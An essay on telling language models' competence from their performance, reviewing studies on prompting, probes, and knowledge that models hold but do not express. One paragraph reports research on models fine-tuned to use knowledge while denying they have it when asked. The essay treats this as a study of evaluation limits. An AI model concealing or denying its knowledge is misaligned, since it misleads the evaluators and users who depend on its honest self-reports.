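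The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. In a passage that Hu and Levy quote, he argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so every failure is a failure of competence. People who misread a complicated sentence often recover if they get more time, whereas more time and resources do not help a model. Hu and Levy interpret this to mean that the network always computes its next-word probabilities from the same weights and context, with nothing comparable to fatigue or distraction.

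The claim about time dates from 2023, and later models have made it outdated. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 restored nearly all the disguised idioms in *Phun-Bench*. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that can take extra processing steps without writing anything. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". With the same weights and the same sentence, it preferred "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

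A defender of Katzir could reply that a model with more steps is a different system with its own competence. By the same reasoning, the imagined model would be competent at choosing articles and incompetent at answering questions about sound. This describes its behaviour accurately, but if each model has a separate competence for each task, the term adds no information beyond the test scores, and an evaluator can't use it to predict which failures a better prompt would fix.

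### Fair conditions

Psychologists who study infants and animals test for competence by removing obstacles to performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies who drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. Poor control of their hands could explain that, so psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float. The babies looked longer at these than at supported objects, which suggests that they did expect things to fall.

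Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that this failure is better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because an unsuitable vocal tract can't explain it.

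Comparisons between people and language models often break this rule. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over sentences with several nested clauses. People had outperformed models on these sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt in 2023, the models did as well as people or better.

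Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and call the things that prevent a competent system from showing it "auxiliary factors". The three factors are irrelevant task demands, too little computation before the answer, and interference between processes inside the model. As an example of interference, small networks trained on a form of addition can develop a general method and still give wrong answers because sums they memorised earlier interfere with it.

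Whether a demand is irrelevant depends on what the test is for. In one debate that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked analogical reasoning, while defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly. Adding up 22 syllables is likewise irrelevant to whether a model can tell how many "family" has. For the imagined model, understanding the phrase "vowel sound" is an irrelevant demand if the evaluator wants to know whether it distinguishes the sounds, but part of the ability if the evaluator wants a model that can teach phonics.

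"Ideal conditions" also need a limit. A prompt that gives the pronunciation of "hour" would let almost any model answer correctly. A prompt can fairly explain the task or give the model room to work, but it should not supply the information under test. Worked examples can both explain the task and supply that information, as the rhyme lists in Jang and colleagues' prompts show.

### Prompts as experiments

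Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that a language model by itself doesn't answer anything, since it is only a probability distribution. In their view, an evaluator can only test a model together with a prompt and a method of choosing words from the distribution. If a better prompt produces better answers, they count that as a capability of the system that includes that prompt. They reject the view, held by critics of prompted tests, that the prompt stands between the evaluator and the model.

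They compare prompting to behavioural science, in which researchers learn about an organism by varying its situation. On this view, a model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt is useful data. Their example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. One study found that models handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 far better than other shifts. Those three are common on the internet, so the pattern suggests the models had learned particular ciphers from their training text rather than the general rule.

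Holtzman and Tan define prompting to include reading the probabilities that follow a text, so their definition covers much of what Hu and Levy call direct measurement. Holtzman and Tan therefore disagree with the critics less than it seems. Both sides hold that a model's failure with one prompt is little evidence of what it would do with another.

Their approach also handles part of the imagined case well. Kim and Lee's article test was itself a prompt to continue a translation, so anyone who ran it and the direct question on real words could discover that the model passes one and fails the other. Prompts alone could not show that changing one piece of information inside the model affects the article but not the answer. Holtzman and Tan accept such limits and recommend studying a model's internals when the question concerns an exact mechanism, a small model, or processing below the level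 of tokens, which includes the letters and sounds inside a token.

### Understanding as use

Another response is to judge what a model knows by how it can use that knowledge. Yue and colleagues did this when they defined phonological understanding as the flexible use of knowledge in new situations. Millière and Rathkopf hold a related view of competence. On their view, a model with a general method for adding would be competent at addition even if people add differently, but a model that had only memorised an enormous table of sums would not, because it couldn't handle a new sum.

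By this standard, the imagined model understands the distinction as far as it can apply it to new words. Its inability to state the rule matters no more than it does for the many English speakers who put "an" before "hour" without having thought about why. But one use is weak evidence of understanding sound, since a model could choose articles correctly by having learned which words take "an". A pun on "hour" and "our" would be further evidence, because it depends on the silent "h" but has nothing to do with articles. Answering a question is also a use of knowledge, so a model that can apply the distinction but can't answer questions about it understands less than one that can do both.

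*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes models fine-tuned to have specific knowledge that they could apply in later tasks but would deny having when asked. An evaluator who relied on direct questions would wrongly conclude that these models lacked the knowledge. Because the models were trained to deny it, the experiment can't show how often models deny knowledge they can use when they haven't been trained to do so.

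### Correct answers that a model never gives

The best measurements of the gap between what models contain and what they express concern facts, not sounds. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer from their database if the model had not produced it. Another language model marked every answer right or wrong.

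They define knowledge of a fact by how well some score separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

This lets them compare four scores on the same scale. The first three are the probability of the answer given the question, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the answer. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

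One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
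| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would have answered "BMW" about three quarters of the time, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked both right answers highest.

Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In about 7% of questions, the model never produced a right answer and gave the correct one a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many candidates, because with 100 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct answer first about 1% of the time.

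For these facts, asking the model whether an answer was true worked better in every comparison than reading the answer's probability. Hu and Levy found the reverse for grammar. The task is different, since the question shows the model a candidate answer and the model only has to judge it.

The hidden knowledge was hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they also added the correct answers that the models had failed to produce, but adding them requires already knowing the answers.

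### What else the probe could be reading

Part of the 40% may come from the probe's training on labelled examples of this task, since the other scores involved no such training. A stricter test would also add wrong names that the model had never produced, to check that the probe doesn't simply give high scores to names of the kind found in the database.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) raise a broader doubt about probes in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states often did about as well as probes on the model's own. Such probes may therefore largely detect whether a question is easy, which any model's hidden states can reflect. The models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions on which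 the models differed. On these questions, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

This objection has less force against Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe compares several answers to one question. The question's difficulty is the same for every answer, so it can't affect their order. If another model's hidden states ranked the answers equally well, both models might contain the fact.

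*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models produce false answers through the same internal steps as correct ones when the false answers rest on associations from training. It concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe could give a high score to any answer strongly associated with the question. That may be true of many items, though in the Volvo example the probe scored the right answer higher than a wrong one with a much stronger association.

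Even a correct reading of the hidden states does not mean that the model is close to answering correctly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, point out that different tests for hidden facts give different results about which facts a model has. They instead used three decoding methods to test whether the first token of the right answer could be recovered from the middle layers. In a substantial share of failures it could, but the model still produced another token. They then changed the final hidden state so that it supported the right token as strongly as in the model's typical successes. In most of their models, this made the right token rank first in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. For example, a model may get the first token of a name right and still give the wrong surname.

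Ruscio and Thompson also found facts that a model could state with one prompt format but not with another. When they copied late internal states from the successful run into the failed one, support for the right answer carried over. In those cases, the failure clearly wasn't due to missing knowledge.

### Hidden, or hard to recall?

Models may be able to state these facts under the right conditions, in which case "hidden" is the wrong description. Calderon and colleagues tested this without access to internal states, so they could include commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original text up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions without that text. Two questions followed the order of the source, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The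 other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that such models couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This is further evidence that more time can help a model. The questions required no chain of deductions, so the reasoning probably helped the models find the facts.

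The definitions exaggerate the gap, however. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four others. Suppose a model had a 92% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently. It would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.08²) and to know 72% of them (0.92⁴), even though all six tests were equally hard for it. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. The comparison between the two directions avoids this problem because both are scored the same way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they had trouble producing.

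Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit some of the knowledge other researchers have found only in hidden states. This is encouraging for evaluators who can't see inside a model. It also means that a probe outperforming one prompt doesn't prove that every prompt would fail.

### Deciding that a model lacks an ability

Some evaluators don't need to know whether a model that fails a test lacks the knowledge being tested. The developer of a reading app that displays syllable counts needs to know how often the model's counts are right, and probing the hidden states would not help a child who sees the wrong number. That question matters when someone makes a wider claim, such as Plecháč and colleagues' conclusion that language models lack any phonetic representation.

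Before making such a claim, an evaluator should find out how often the model fails the test when it does have the information. The 0.4 in the example above was invented, but an evaluator can estimate the rate, for example by collecting words whose sounds the model handles correctly in its own writing, such as rhymes with different spellings, and then asking about them. If the model gets 40 out of 100 wrong, the rate is about 0.4. Asking an easy question in the same format also helps, such as whether "hour" names a unit of time. A model that fails this has a problem with the format, so its answers about vowels are poor evidence of what it knows.

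The next step is a test that fails for different reasons. Suppose the evaluator, after seeing the model fail one question, asks it to complete a couplet. A model that knows the sounds has a 0.2 chance of failing this, and one that doesn't has a 0.9 chance. If the two tests share no obstacles, a second failure lowers the probability of knowledge from 0.30 to about 0.09, much further than four more questions of the old kind did. A success would raise it to 0.77, outweighing the earlier failure.

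Without access to a model's internals, an evaluator can still vary the task, offer a choice of answers, add examples, and switch written reasoning on or off. Calderon and colleagues' method also suggests testing pronunciation by giving the model the beginning of a dictionary entry for "hour" and letting it continue. A model that supplies the right symbols has the pronunciation stored, even if it answers questions about vowel sounds incorrectly. Sampling the same prompt many times is less useful, because a probe could immediately pick out some answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models failed to produce in 1,000 attempts.

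If the service lists the most probable tokens, the evaluator can look for the right answer among them. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers often appear there even when a model answers incorrectly or replies that it is unsure. But the right answer may appear by chance, especially if there are few plausible answers, so the evaluator should also check how often equally common wrong answers appear.

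With open weights, an evaluator can also use probes and interventions. A positive result from either can overturn the conclusion, based on failed prompts, that a model lacks a property. A negative result supports that conclusion only if the same method detects the property in a model that has it. The evidence for absence is strongest when the evaluator has identified the likely obstacles and removed them one at a time, and the model still fails, as with Nim.
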